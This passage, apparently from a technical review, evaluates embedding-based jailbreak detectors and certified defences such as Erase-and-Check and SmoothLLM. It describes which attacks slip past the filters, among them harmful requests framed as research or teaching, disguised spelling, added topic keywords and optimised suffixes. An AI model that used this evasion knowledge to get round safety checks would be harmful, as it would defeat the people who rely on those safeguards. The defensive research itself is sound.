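The constant τ, set to 0.05, controls how strongly the closest anchor affects U. As τ shrinks towards zero, U approaches 1 minus the highest cosine, so only the closest anchor counts. As τ grows, U approaches 1 minus the average of the ten cosines. The final score is U for the unsafe anchors minus U for the safe ones, so a higher score means a safer text, whereas in the other formulas here it means a less safe one.

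For example, with two anchors per group, a text might have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with the unsafe anchors and 0.85 with both safe anchors. The averages are equal, but the one close match lowers U to about 0.128 for the unsafe anchors, compared with 0.150 for the safe ones. The score is therefore −0.022, on the unsafe side.

The method requires most texts around each harmful anchor to be harmful, but the anchors can lie anywhere. The exact settings seem to matter little. On one dataset, the AUC changed by only about 0.01 when Li and colleagues varied τ from 0.01 to 1 and the number of neighbours from 5 to 50.

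A frozen encoder learned to group texts by general similarity, not by whether they break a rule. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, therefore retrain the encoder before they build the anchors. They show it pairs of texts and minimise this loss:

L = ln(1 + Σ exp[λ(sₙ − sₚ)])

Here sₚ is the cosine similarity between two texts with the same label, sₙ is the cosine similarity between a harmful text and a benign one (a mixed pair), and λ is a scaling constant. The sum covers every combination of a same-label pair and a mixed pair in the training batch. The loss is small only when same-label pairs are more similar than mixed pairs, so training pulls each class together and pushes the two classes apart.

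K-means then yields several anchors per class, which Qiu and Li call prototypes. The check measures cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, to the nearest harmful prototype (dₕ) and the nearest benign one (d_b). Their formula for the score simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + exp((dₕ − d_b)/T))

With T = 0.1, the three texts in the worked example would score 0.99, 0.78 and 0.22. T changes how sharply p moves between 0 and 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the decision depends only on which prototype is nearer. Retraining the encoder contributes much more than the formula, and raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points across four datasets. If the defender keeps the new weights private, retraining may also prevent an attacker from having an exact copy of the encoder. The check relies on the retrained encoder placing new attacks near old ones, as it did with the training examples.

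### Modelling only harmless text

Collections of attacks go out of date, but a check can work without one. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyPE, a check for models that link text with images. HyPE treats a harmful prompt as an outlier among harmless ones.

HyPE uses an encoder that places prompts in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows much faster with distance from the centre than it does in ordinary space. The check measures each prompt's distance from a fixed centre. If K is the constant that describes the curvature and x₀ is the first coordinate of the prompt's embedding, the distance formula simplifies to:

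d = (1/√K) arccosh(√K · x₀)

HyPE flags the prompt if d is greater than a radius R. The radius is the only parameter the check learns, and training chooses it by minimising the following expression over n harmless prompts:

½R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

The first term increases with the radius, and the second adds a penalty for each harmless prompt outside it. Setting the slope to zero shows that the best radius leaves out a fraction of about νR of the harmless training prompts. The false positive rate on the training data therefore depends largely on ν, which Maljkovic and colleagues set to 0.0325.

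This works if harmless prompts form a compact region around the centre and harmful ones fall outside it. Both conditions look doubtful in a clinic. A legitimate question about a rare disease could lie far from the centre, and the disguised nursing exercise could lie well inside. HyPE also depends on harmful examples more than its training procedure suggests, because an earlier project trained its encoder on paired safe and unsafe material. Maljkovic and colleagues fit only a radius, so the separation between the classes has to come from that encoder.

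### Choosing the threshold

Developers normally choose a threshold using validation data, which are labelled texts kept separate from the training and test sets. Tuning the threshold on the test set would make the check seem better at handling new text than it is.

Suppose the clinic will accept a false positive rate of 1 percent and has 1,000 permitted messages for validation. It ranks them by score and puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest, so that the check flags ten. Recall is then the share of violations in the validation set that score above the threshold. The 1 percent rate is only an estimate, because ten flags in 1,000 are compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. With only 100 permitted messages, the threshold would depend on a single message.

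Alanova and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest recall at a false positive rate of 1 percent or less. Qiu and Li choose the one that gives the highest accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues maximise F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are violations. Accuracy and F1 both depend on how common violations are in the validation data, and researchers often use validation sets in which about half the texts are harmful.

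The same imbalance affects how to interpret p. Suppose a check gives a text a score of 0.9, and this is an accurate probability in data where half the texts are violations, so the odds are 9 to 1. If only one message in 1,000 at the clinic is a violation, the odds for a text with that score fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9 percent.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets and languages, because the same cosine doesn't mean the same thing in each. To keep false positives near 1 percent, Alanova and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.79 for English prompts in one dataset and 0.73 for the same prompts in one Arabic translation. In another dataset, 0.60 was enough for English. They also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, calibrated to flag about 1 percent of permitted texts, but in the first dataset even a higher threshold of 0.725 flagged 28 percent of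 permitted English prompts. Broyde and Joshi don't claim that their thresholds would transfer, and leave each operator to calibrate its own.

Different attacks can also call for different thresholds. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts that hid harmful requests inside research or teaching scenarios, and their usual threshold of 0.25 caught none of them. They report that a threshold of 0.03 caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts. The lack of false alarms is hard to reconcile with the classifier's 95 percent precision at 0.25, which implies that some harmless prompts scored above even the higher threshold. They also chose 0.03 after seeing how these attacks scored, so the result is weak evidence about new attacks.

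### Allowing, blocking and escalating

With one threshold, the check can only allow or block. Broyde and Joshi add a second, which turns the check into the first stage of a cascade:

- if p is below T_safe, allow the text;
- if p is at least T_safe but below T_block, send it to an LLM judge;
- if p is T_block or higher, block it.

The same rule works for scores that aren't probabilities. In the worked example, thresholds of −0.2 and 0.2 would block the plain harmful request, which scores 0.48, and escalate both the legitimate question and the disguised request. The embedding check can't rank those two correctly, but a judge that evaluates their meaning might. A wider band sends more such cases to the judge but adds delay.

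A cascade with a single threshold allows every text that scores below it and sends the rest to the judge. This protects legitimate users, because the judge can release a text that the first check wrongly flagged. Violations that score low still get through, because the judge never receives them, and the judge may also release a violation that the first check had caught. With two thresholds, high-scoring violations never reach the judge, so it can't release them by mistake.

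The score can also change how the model responds. Wong and colleagues use it to select the instructions that accompany the prompt, from mild guidance for a low score to a strict refusal policy for a high one. A borderline question from a patient might then get a cautious answer instead of a refusal. But this leaves the final decision to the model, and the check was added because of the model's weaknesses.

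### Speed, privacy and inspection

The encoder takes most of the running time. On a T4, a modest graphics processor, Li and colleagues measured 10.4 milliseconds to encode a text and 0.15 milliseconds to compare the result with the anchors. Even with 13,811 anchors of 1,024 numbers each, the comparison needs only about 14 million multiplications per text, which a modern processor does very quickly.

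An LLM judge is a much larger model than an embedding model, and it usually has to generate at least a few tokens to give its verdict. Broyde and Joshi ran their embedding checks on a laptop and measured 5.2 milliseconds per text with MiniLM and 39.0 with BGE-Large. A Google model they used as a judge over the internet took 568.8 milliseconds. Part of that gap comes from the network, since an embedding service they also called over the internet took 121.6 milliseconds. A patient would hardly notice a half-second delay in a single reply, but an agent that needs ten checks in a row would spend about 5.7 seconds waiting for the judge, compared with 0.4 seconds for BGE-Large.

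Ahmed and colleagues report a headline time of 37.6 milliseconds, against 255 for the guardrail model Llama Guard 2, but their figure covers only the encoder and their fastest classifier. Complete requests with that classifier averaged 55 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 percent took 285 or more.

Small encoders also make private hosting practical. A clinic can run the whole check on its own server, so patients' messages don't have to go to an outside moderation service. A cascade is less private if its judge runs elsewhere, because every escalated message leaves the clinic. Broyde and Joshi point out that the extra hardware for private hosting could cost more than the fees it saves, but they didn't test this.

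The operator can also inspect how the check reached its score. With a bank of known attacks, staff can look up the stored prompt closest to a blocked message and judge whether the resemblance is real. If it isn't, they can delete that anchor. They can also add a newly discovered attack without retraining anything. An anchor that averages a whole cluster is harder to interpret, and the 384 weights of a logistic regression have no obvious individual meaning. Even with a bank of single prompts, resemblance to the nearest anchor doesn't establish that a message breaks the clinic's rule.

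## What embedding checks catch and miss in tests

A new message's embedding can be close to that of a known attack because the two messages make the same forbidden request, concern the same topic, or use the same words. In many published tests, the harmful and harmless texts differ in all three ways at once, so the results can't show whether embeddings separate forbidden requests from permitted ones or only separate topics and wording.

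### Why encoders reward shared topic

Developers build many general-purpose encoders for search and train them on huge numbers of matching pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it. A common method raises the similarity between each text and its partner and lowers its similarity to randomly chosen partners of other texts. If the right partner for a question about metformin sits among random texts about football and tax, the encoder can find it by topic alone. Training therefore does little to make the encoder represent finer differences, such as whether a sentence tells a patient to take a drug or to avoid it.

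In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the more basic principle that encoders learn a word's meaning from the words around it. Opposites tend to appear in similar contexts, so they get similar vectors. With MPNet, a widely used encoder, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the claim that global warming is a hoax, but only 0.78 to the claim that it is undoubtedly real.

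They also used the NevIR test, in which each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, one relevant to each query. A model passes an item only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Random ranking would pass 25 percent of items, but MPNet passed 8.1 percent. A score below chance makes sense because a model that ignored negation would rank the same document first for both queries and fail every item.

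Newer encoders, including some that link text to sound, have the same weakness. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two long, nearly identical sentences had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that in one text-audio encoder, negating a concept changed the embedding only 12 percent as much as replacing the concept did.

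The encoder may keep the negation, however. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in the text encoder of a model that links text with images, adding "not" moved an embedding by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The vector contained this information, but cosine similarity gave it too little weight when combining all the entries into one number. A linear probe might recover such a difference, but only if the encoder has kept it.

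### Separating wording from meaning

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Jailbreak filters serve a different purpose but depend on the same measure. One of the audited programs, already in use, was designed to flag a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. The lowest cosine was 0.83. One rewrite changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and scored 0.96.

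The program also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything. A better threshold would hardly have helped, since even one tuned on the test data gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each group, and 0.5 is chance.) The similarity score did worst when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity or unit, which is alarming for a clinic whose rule specifies an amount in milligrams.

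Frias's explanation is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they restate it. The Jaccard index measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. When Frias compared the two kinds, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal in those tests scored as closer to the original than any faithful restatement did.

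But that comparison makes encoders look worse than they are, because its disagreeing sentences share more words with the original than its agreeing ones do. It used only half of a set of 80 pairs that Frias had built to distinguish wording from meaning. For each original sentence, the full set has versions that agree and versions that disagree, each with both high and low word overlap. With overlap held equal, nine encoder configurations separated agreement from disagreement with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.82. The configuration in the audited program was near chance. The same embeddings separated high from low overlap with AUCs of at least 0.975.

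The two best encoders had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90 at telling a reversal from a paraphrase with the same high overlap, and several others came close on one of the two tasks. So all the encoders tested respond mainly to wording, but some also carry a usable signal about meaning. The sample was small, with ten pairs for each combination and task, and only one annotator labelled it. Contrastive pairs of clinical requests apply the same principle to the clinic's problem.

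### When harmless requests resemble harmful ones

Li and colleagues tested HoloAegis, their check that uses many anchors and a frozen encoder, against WildGuard, a guardrail model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives AUCs for both on the same test sets.

| Test set | HoloAegis | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| HarmBench | 0.987 | 0.789 |
| XSTest | 0.625 | 0.982 |

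The small check matches the large model on ToxicChat, which contains messages that real users sent to a chatbot. HoloAegis does only a little better than chance on XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. This result is expected from a check that responds mainly to topic and wording. A clinic's traffic probably resembles XSTest more than ToxicChat in that patients ask both permitted and forbidden questions about the same medicines.

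Adding more anchors didn't solve the problem. In the first version of the paper, the AUC on XSTest fell from 0.80 with 30 anchors to 0.63 with 200. That version also called the method's accuracy state of the art, although its table showed a lower average AUC for HoloAegis (0.876) than for Llama Guard 3 (0.951). The figures in the table above come from the second version, which corrects the first.

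The high scores also need caution. Li and colleagues built the anchors from labelled data belonging to the same benchmarks, so the check had examples of what each benchmark counts as harmful. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, but calculating an AUC also requires harmless ones, and the paper's description of its datasets doesn't give their source. If they came from another collection, the check could have scored well by recognising differences in style or length. WildGuard scored low on HarmBench after scoring very high on XSTest, which is another reason to check how the HarmBench test set was put together.

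The first version also reports an AUC of 1.0000 for detecting invented facts on a set of 400 items. An encoder can't look anything up, so a perfect score suggests that the true and false items differed in some way besides their truth.

To train and test Reflex-Guard, the local check that runs a small classifier on embeddings, Ahmed and colleagues took all 15,000 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and the harmful ones from four other collections. Seven kinds of classifier reached AUCs between 0.969 and 0.990, and the best caught 95.9 percent of harmful prompts. The researchers rightly tested on harmful prompts from different collections than those used for training, but the harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval both times. A classifier could therefore have done well by recognising AlpacaEval's style and flagging everything else. Testing on harmless prompts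 from a collection not used in training would have shown whether this happened.

JailbreakBench makes that shortcut harder because its 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests cover similar themes. On its English prompts, the bank of known attacks that Alanova and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.62 in one of their tables and 0.72 in another. On a set made up largely of standard jailbreak and injection prompts, the bank's AUC was 0.99.

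### Disguised spelling, harmless framing and added keywords

Disguised spelling, in which digits or symbols replace letters, reduced HoloAegis's AUC from 0.958 to 0.881. The chance that it ranks a random violation below a random permitted text therefore rose from about 4 to 12 percent.

Meaningless suffixes had less effect on Reflex-Guard. It caught all 60 prompts with suffixes like those from the GCG optimisation attack, with an average score of 0.79. The harmful request still dominated the averaged embedding. However, Ahmed and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew the encoder and could optimise the suffix against it.

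Harmful requests framed as research or teaching, which are similar to the nursing exercise, produced the opposite result. Their average score was 0.05, and the usual threshold of 0.25 caught none of the 60. Ahmed and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.03 separated them perfectly from harmless prompts, but their figures conflict. They also report that most of the framed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, below that threshold, and that the highest-scoring harmless prompt scored 0.027.

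Even consistent figures would not show whether a low threshold detects harm or only a research or teaching framing, because the harmless prompts were general instructions rather than requests from real researchers and teachers. To find out, a clinic would have to include real nursing exercises among its permitted texts.

An attacker can also add words from the permitted topic. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi studied this in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, using a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. The chatbot's embedding check has an easier task than a safety check because it only has to refuse off-topic questions. The researchers compared two methods. The centroid method averages the embeddings of 86 on-topic questions and refuses any message too far from that average. A support vector machine (SVM) uses those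 questions and 86 off-topic ones, and separates the two groups with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

They then put one to five random export-control terms in front of each off-topic question. The table shows the percentage of 336 such questions that each method still refused.

| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | SVM, 1 term | SVM, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
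| BGE, based on Gemma 2 | 98.5 | 100 | 98.2 | 51.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4 | 28.6 | 97.0 | 70.2 |
| Multilingual E5 | 55.1 | 8.9 | 98.2 | 68.5 |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 64.3 |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 78.0 | 19.6 | 89.3 | 56.6 |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid is more robust than the SVM. They suggest that loose keywords dilute a message and push it away from the tight cluster of real questions. But the centroid consistently does better with only one of the five encoders, and the SVM usually does better with the other four. They also didn't measure how many legitimate questions each method refuses. This matters because a centroid check with a very strict threshold would refuse every attack in the table but also most legitimate questions.

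### New datasets and new languages

Retraining the encoder helps greatly when the new texts resemble the training data. Qiu and Li took the MPNet encoder that had done badly on negation, retrained it on labelled examples, and built prototypes (averages of clusters) for harmful and harmless texts. Accuracy rose from 78.7 to 95.2 percent on WildJailbreak, which includes harmless prompts that look like attacks.

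Qiu and Li then tested whether this learning carried over to other datasets. They built a check from each of four datasets and applied it, with its threshold unchanged, to the other three. Mean accuracy over the 12 transfers was 71.9 percent, compared with 80.5 to 95.2 percent when training and test data came from the same dataset. Two of the transfers shared some prompts between training and test, and both exceeded 90 percent. The other ten averaged 68.0 percent, not far above the 52 to 63 percent that a check would get by flagging everything.

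Some of this loss reflects differences in task between the datasets. Two contain single prompts, one contains questions with their answers, and one contains attacks that use substituted words. The types of error also varied. The check built from WildJailbreak had an AUC of 0.63 on BeaverTails, the set of questions and answers, so no threshold could have made it accurate. The check built from BeaverTails had an AUC of 0.73 on WildJailbreak, but it missed 58 percent of violations and flagged 13 percent of permitted texts, partly because of its threshold.

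Logistic regression on the same embeddings did slightly worse on average (70.3 percent). It wrongly flagged more harmless texts than the prototypes did (47 percent against 33 percent) but missed fewer violations (17 percent against 26 percent).

Changing the language of prompts can affect detection less than changing the dataset. Alanova and colleagues used two translation programs to translate English prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, then compared the translations with an English bank of known attacks. The table shows the percentage of violations that their main encoder, BGE-M3, caught at a false positive rate of about 1 percent.

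| Test set | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source as the bank | 25.6 | 20.1 to 22.8 |
| Standard jailbreak and injection prompts | 91.9 | 78.5 to 87.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0 | 14.0 to 21.0 |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3 | 4.5 to 6.4 |

Translation lowered the check's recall somewhat on the first three sets, but the gap in recall between the second and fourth sets is far larger. Recall also depended on the encoder. On one Chinese translation of the first set, BGE-M3 caught 21.6 percent of violations and a multilingual E5 encoder caught 4.8 percent. Every test prompt was originally written in English, so the results provide little evidence about attacks originally written in Arabic.

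Alanova and colleagues also put the check in front of three language models. On the first set, it reduced successful jailbreaks by an average of 96 percent. This can't have happened at a false positive rate of 1 percent, where the check catches only about a quarter of violations. Where any jailbreak still succeeded, their figures imply that only about 4 to 14 of the 500 harmful prompts got past the check. The check must therefore have used a much lower threshold, which probably made it flag many harmless prompts too, as in the test of bank size. On Aegis 2.0, successful jailbreaks fell by only 19 percent.

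Rzepka and colleagues also tested checks built only from Japanese text on 34 off-topic questions in English. The SVM refused at least 97 percent of the questions with every encoder, and the centroid refused between 79 and 100 percent. The encoder trained only on Japanese refused all of them with both methods, which suggests that it may have rejected the questions simply for being in English. It might also have refused a legitimate customer writing in English.

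### Three causes of failure

A missed attack looks the same to the clinic whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder discards or barely represents the relevant difference | Low AUC on contrastive pairs, even with similar examples among the anchors | Retrain or replace the encoder, or use a check that reads the text itself |
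| The anchors don't cover the case | Good results on familiar attacks, but new ones lie far from every harmful anchor | Add harmful and harmless anchors of the new kind |
| The threshold doesn't transfer | High AUC, but low recall or many false alarms | Recalibrate on local messages |

XSTest shows most clearly that the encoder contributes to failures, since HoloAegis failed on it even with anchors drawn from XSTest itself. Before replacing the encoder, a defender can train a linear probe on contrastive pairs to see whether the embeddings already contain the relevant difference but the check underuses it. In Qiu and Li's tests, retraining improved logistic regression by 4 to 13 percentage points and the prototypes by 9 to 18, probably because logistic regression was already using information in the original embeddings that distances to prototypes didn't capture.

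If the probe also fails, the next step is to retrain the encoder. Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on sentences that a language model had negated or hedged, which raised its score on NevIR from 8.1 to 40.6 percent but lowered its score on general search tasks from 43.1 to 35.8. A clinic that uses the encoder only for safety checks could accept that loss, but one that also searches medical records with it might need two encoders.

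Missing anchors are easier to fix. In the case of the nursing exercise, staff could tell this problem from an encoder problem by adding several disguised exercises to the harmful anchors and several genuine nursing questions to the harmless ones, then testing the check on new examples of both. If the check now separates them, missing anchors were the cause. If both kinds still get similar scores, the encoder is more likely the cause. The harmless anchors are essential because, with harmful anchors alone, the check might start blocking all nursing questions.

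Separating attacks into more distinct groups does not remove the need to cover new ones. When Qiu and Li retrained their encoder to make subgroups of harmful prompts more distinct, the AUC of the prototype check fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on one dataset and from 0.877 to 0.833 on another.

Threshold failures take the least work to fix, provided that the clinic has enough labelled messages of its own. But recalibration can't help if the right threshold varies between messages. In Frias's tests, the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap. Frias tried to correct for this with a formula that used both overlap and cosine, fitted to the 80 matched pairs. Its balanced accuracy was 0.75 on one set of rewrites but only 0.53 on another from a separate writing session. A clinic should therefore test any repair on messages its designers didn't write. Checks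 that probe a language model's activations need the same test, because they can also fail to transfer.

### Whether language models fail on the same texts

One defense of embedding checks is that LLM judges also have blind spots, and that the two kinds of check fail on different texts. The HoloAegis results give this some support. WildGuard, an LLM judge, did far better than the embedding check on XSTest and far worse on HarmBench, although the HarmBench comparison is weaker because the source of its harmless examples is unknown.

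The other main evidence comes from Qiu and Li, whose prototypes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.99 on their four datasets, compared with between 0.65 and 0.73 for Llama Guard 3. This comparison favored the prototypes, because Qiu and Li had adapted them to each dataset but used Llama Guard as released, with its own definition of harm. Their transfer results allow a fairer comparison. The prototypes averaged an AUC of 0.73 on unfamiliar datasets, excluding the two transfers with shared prompts. Llama Guard averaged about 0.69 on the same mix, so most of the prototypes' advantage came from familiarity with the data.

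Neither study shows what share of a judge's misses the embedding check catches. Li and colleagues assert that the two checks' errors are only weakly correlated, but they don't measure this. If each check misses 10 percent of violations and the errors are independent, only 1 percent get past both, but if they miss the same violations, the second check adds nothing.

The defender has to run both checks on every message to get the full benefit, because a cascade never sends low-scoring violations to the judge. Blocking a message whenever either check flags it would fix that but increase over-refusal. Two checks that each wrongly flag 5 percent of permitted messages would together wrongly flag nearly 10 percent if their errors were independent.

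## What can be proved about robustness

Every result so far comes from a sample of attacks, and an attacker can write one that no sample contains. A certificate is a proof that no input change of a stated kind and size can alter a decision, so it also covers changes that nobody has tried. For an embedding check with a linear score, such a proof takes only a few lines.

### The margin of a linear score

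Suppose a check gives an embedding q the score s(q) = w · q + c and blocks the text if the score is above 0. If a rewording moves the embedding from q to q′, the score changes by

s(q′) − s(q) = w · (q′ − q)

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the score changes by at most ‖w‖ × ‖q′ − q‖. The decision can flip only if this change is at least as large as the score itself. The embedding must therefore move a distance of at least

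r = |s(q)| / ‖w‖

This distance is the certified radius. The clinic's invented check has one harmful anchor h and one benign anchor b. Its score, (h − b) · q, is linear, with c = 0 and w = h − b = (0.8, 0, −0.8), which has length 1.131. The plain harmful request scored 0.48, so its certified radius is 0.48/1.131 = 0.424.

The distance between two embeddings of length 1 is √(2 − 2cos). The table measures three other texts against the plain request.

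| Text | Cosine with the plain request | Distance | Within the radius? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.316 | Yes | Certain to be blocked |
| Legitimate question on the same topic | 0.864 | 0.522 | No | Wrongly blocked |
| Harmful request in a professional frame | 0.768 | 0.681 | No | Wrongly allowed |

The guarantee covers the paraphrase but not the professionally framed request, which the check allows. A text outside the radius can still get the same decision, because movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The legitimate question, for example, lies outside the radius, and the check still blocks it.

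A cosine of 0.95 is realistic for a paraphrase. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT paraphrase clinical questions and answers without changing any medical facts. Using a small MiniLM encoder, they found that the average cosine between original and paraphrase was about 0.95 for the questions and 0.94 for the answers. But these are averages over paraphrases written to be faithful, and an attacker would look for the paraphrase that moves the embedding furthest.

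### From vectors to words

Attackers change words, and the encoder determines how far those changes move the embedding. To turn the margin into a guarantee about text, a defender needs an upper limit on that movement. For example, if replacing one token could never move the embedding by more than 0.1, any four replacements would leave the check's result for the plain request unchanged, because they would move its embedding by at most 0.4, which is less than the margin of 0.424.

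Such a limit is hard to establish because each token's vector depends on its neighbours, so replacing one token can change every vector in the average. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that exact worst-case verification is still difficult to scale to modern networks.

Trying every possible edit is practical only when very few tokens change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token request has about a million variants that differ in one token and about 475 billion that differ in two. At the 5.2 milliseconds per text that Broyde and Joshi measured for MiniLM on a laptop, testing all the one-token variants would take about an hour and a half, and testing all the two-token variants would take about 78 years.

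Even with a proven limit, two texts can be close together when the rules permit only one of them. In Frias's audit of similarity software, the rewrite that reversed an instruction about a study drug had a cosine of 0.96 with the original. That is a distance of 0.283, which is closer than the paraphrase with a cosine of 0.95. If a clinic's rules permit one of two such texts and forbid the other, a check certified to give both the same decision must be wrong about one of them.

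### Erasing what an attacker may have added

A proof about text can avoid analyzing the encoder's geometry by treating the whole filter as a black box. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, take this approach with a procedure called Erase-and-Check. It requires a filter that labels texts harmful or harmless, and a maximum number of tokens to erase, d. In its simplest form, it runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has erased d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of these texts harmful.

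Suppose an attacker appends m tokens to a harmful request P, where m is no greater than d. One of the shortened versions lacks exactly those m tokens, so it is identical to P. If the filter flags P by itself, the procedure must block the attack, whatever the added tokens are. Averaging over a collection of harmful requests gives the theorem:

E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[F(P)], for every suffix α of at most d tokens

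Here F(P) is 1 if the filter flags the bare request, EC is 1 if Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt, and each is 0 otherwise. Recall under attack is therefore at least as high as the filter's recall on the bare requests.

The theorem applies when the attacker only adds tokens, at most d of them and all at the end, and the filter already catches the request without them. The defender can measure the filter's recall on bare requests without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues did this with AdvBench, a standard collection of blunt harmful requests. A filter made by prompting the language model Llama 2 caught 92 percent of 520 requests, and a small classifier they trained from DistilBERT caught all 120 requests in a test set. These figures are also the certified recall. The protection is substantial where the conditions hold, since 12 optimised tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's recall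 to zero when it checked only the full prompt.

The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so the filter could be an embedding check. Reflex-Guard, the local check by Ahmed and colleagues, caught 95.9 percent of harmful prompts in their test. With Erase-and-Check around it and d set to 20, it would provably catch at least 95.9 percent of those prompts with any added suffix of up to 20 tokens, even one optimised against the encoder. Each message would need 21 embeddings instead of one, which would take about 109 milliseconds at MiniLM's speed.

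The procedure can also block more permitted texts, because a permitted text must pass every check. If each of 21 checks wrongly flagged 1 percent of permitted texts, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 19 percent. Real errors overlap a great deal, which lowers that figure. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts to prevent false flags. With d at 20, the procedure accepted 97 percent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98 percent with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts, and they may have been easier to tell from harmful ones than a patient's questions about medicines would be.

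The method itself causes some false alarms. A patient might write, "How many milligrams should I start tonight? Don't tell me, just say who I should call." The clinic's rules allow an answer, since referral to a clinician is the safe reply. But the first sentence alone breaks the rule, so if the filter catches that sentence and d is large enough, Erase-and-Check will block the message. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to large certificates against suffixes, because a few added words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

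Attackers can also put tokens elsewhere. To cover one block of up to d tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the procedure must check roughly n × d versions. This is still practical with a small filter. DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens on a powerful graphics processor. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the number of versions grows roughly as n to the power d. The time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six.

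Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30 percent of the shortened versions, which caught more than 90 percent of optimised suffixes in less than 0.03 seconds. This is faster but no longer provides a proof, because the random sample may leave out the version with exactly the suffix removed.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for classifiers that are too complicated to analyse directly. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and bases the decision on the share of copies that get each label. A small change to the input only slightly changes which copies are likely, so it can change each label's share only by a limited amount.

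Researchers developed the method for images, where the alteration is usually Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gets the winning label, the majority decision can't change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a linear embedding check, this radius is the same as the original margin. The plain request has p = Φ(0.424/σ), so its radius is again 0.424 for any σ.

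SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, applies the idea to the prompt's characters. According to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), it makes several copies of the prompt, ten by default, and replaces a random 10 percent of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a successful jailbreak or not. The user receives a randomly chosen answer from the majority group. Changing a few characters often stops an optimised suffix from working, but the model can usually still read an ordinary question with typing errors.

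Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, restate SmoothLLM's guarantee. It applies to suffixes that are "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let a be the probability that a single copy has enough changes to stop the attack. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

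where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the vote raises a success rate of 80 percent per copy to 99.4 percent, but it lowers a rate of 30 percent to 15 percent.

The condition concerns the attack, whereas the theorem for Erase-and-Check holds for any added tokens within its limit. A defender can estimate k only for suffixes that are already known. A fluent prompt such as the disguised nursing exercise has no separate suffix, and the request stays clear even with a few wrong letters. In that case, a and the guaranteed success rate are both close to zero.

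The results of Hase and colleagues fit this account. On Vicuna-13B, an older open model, SmoothLLM reduced the attack success rate of optimised suffixes from 94 to 7 percent, but that of fluent prompts written by another language model only from 84.1 to 65.8 percent. The altered characters also made the model less useful. A judge preferred its answers to a fixed set of reference answers in 27.8 percent of comparisons, down from 61.5 percent.

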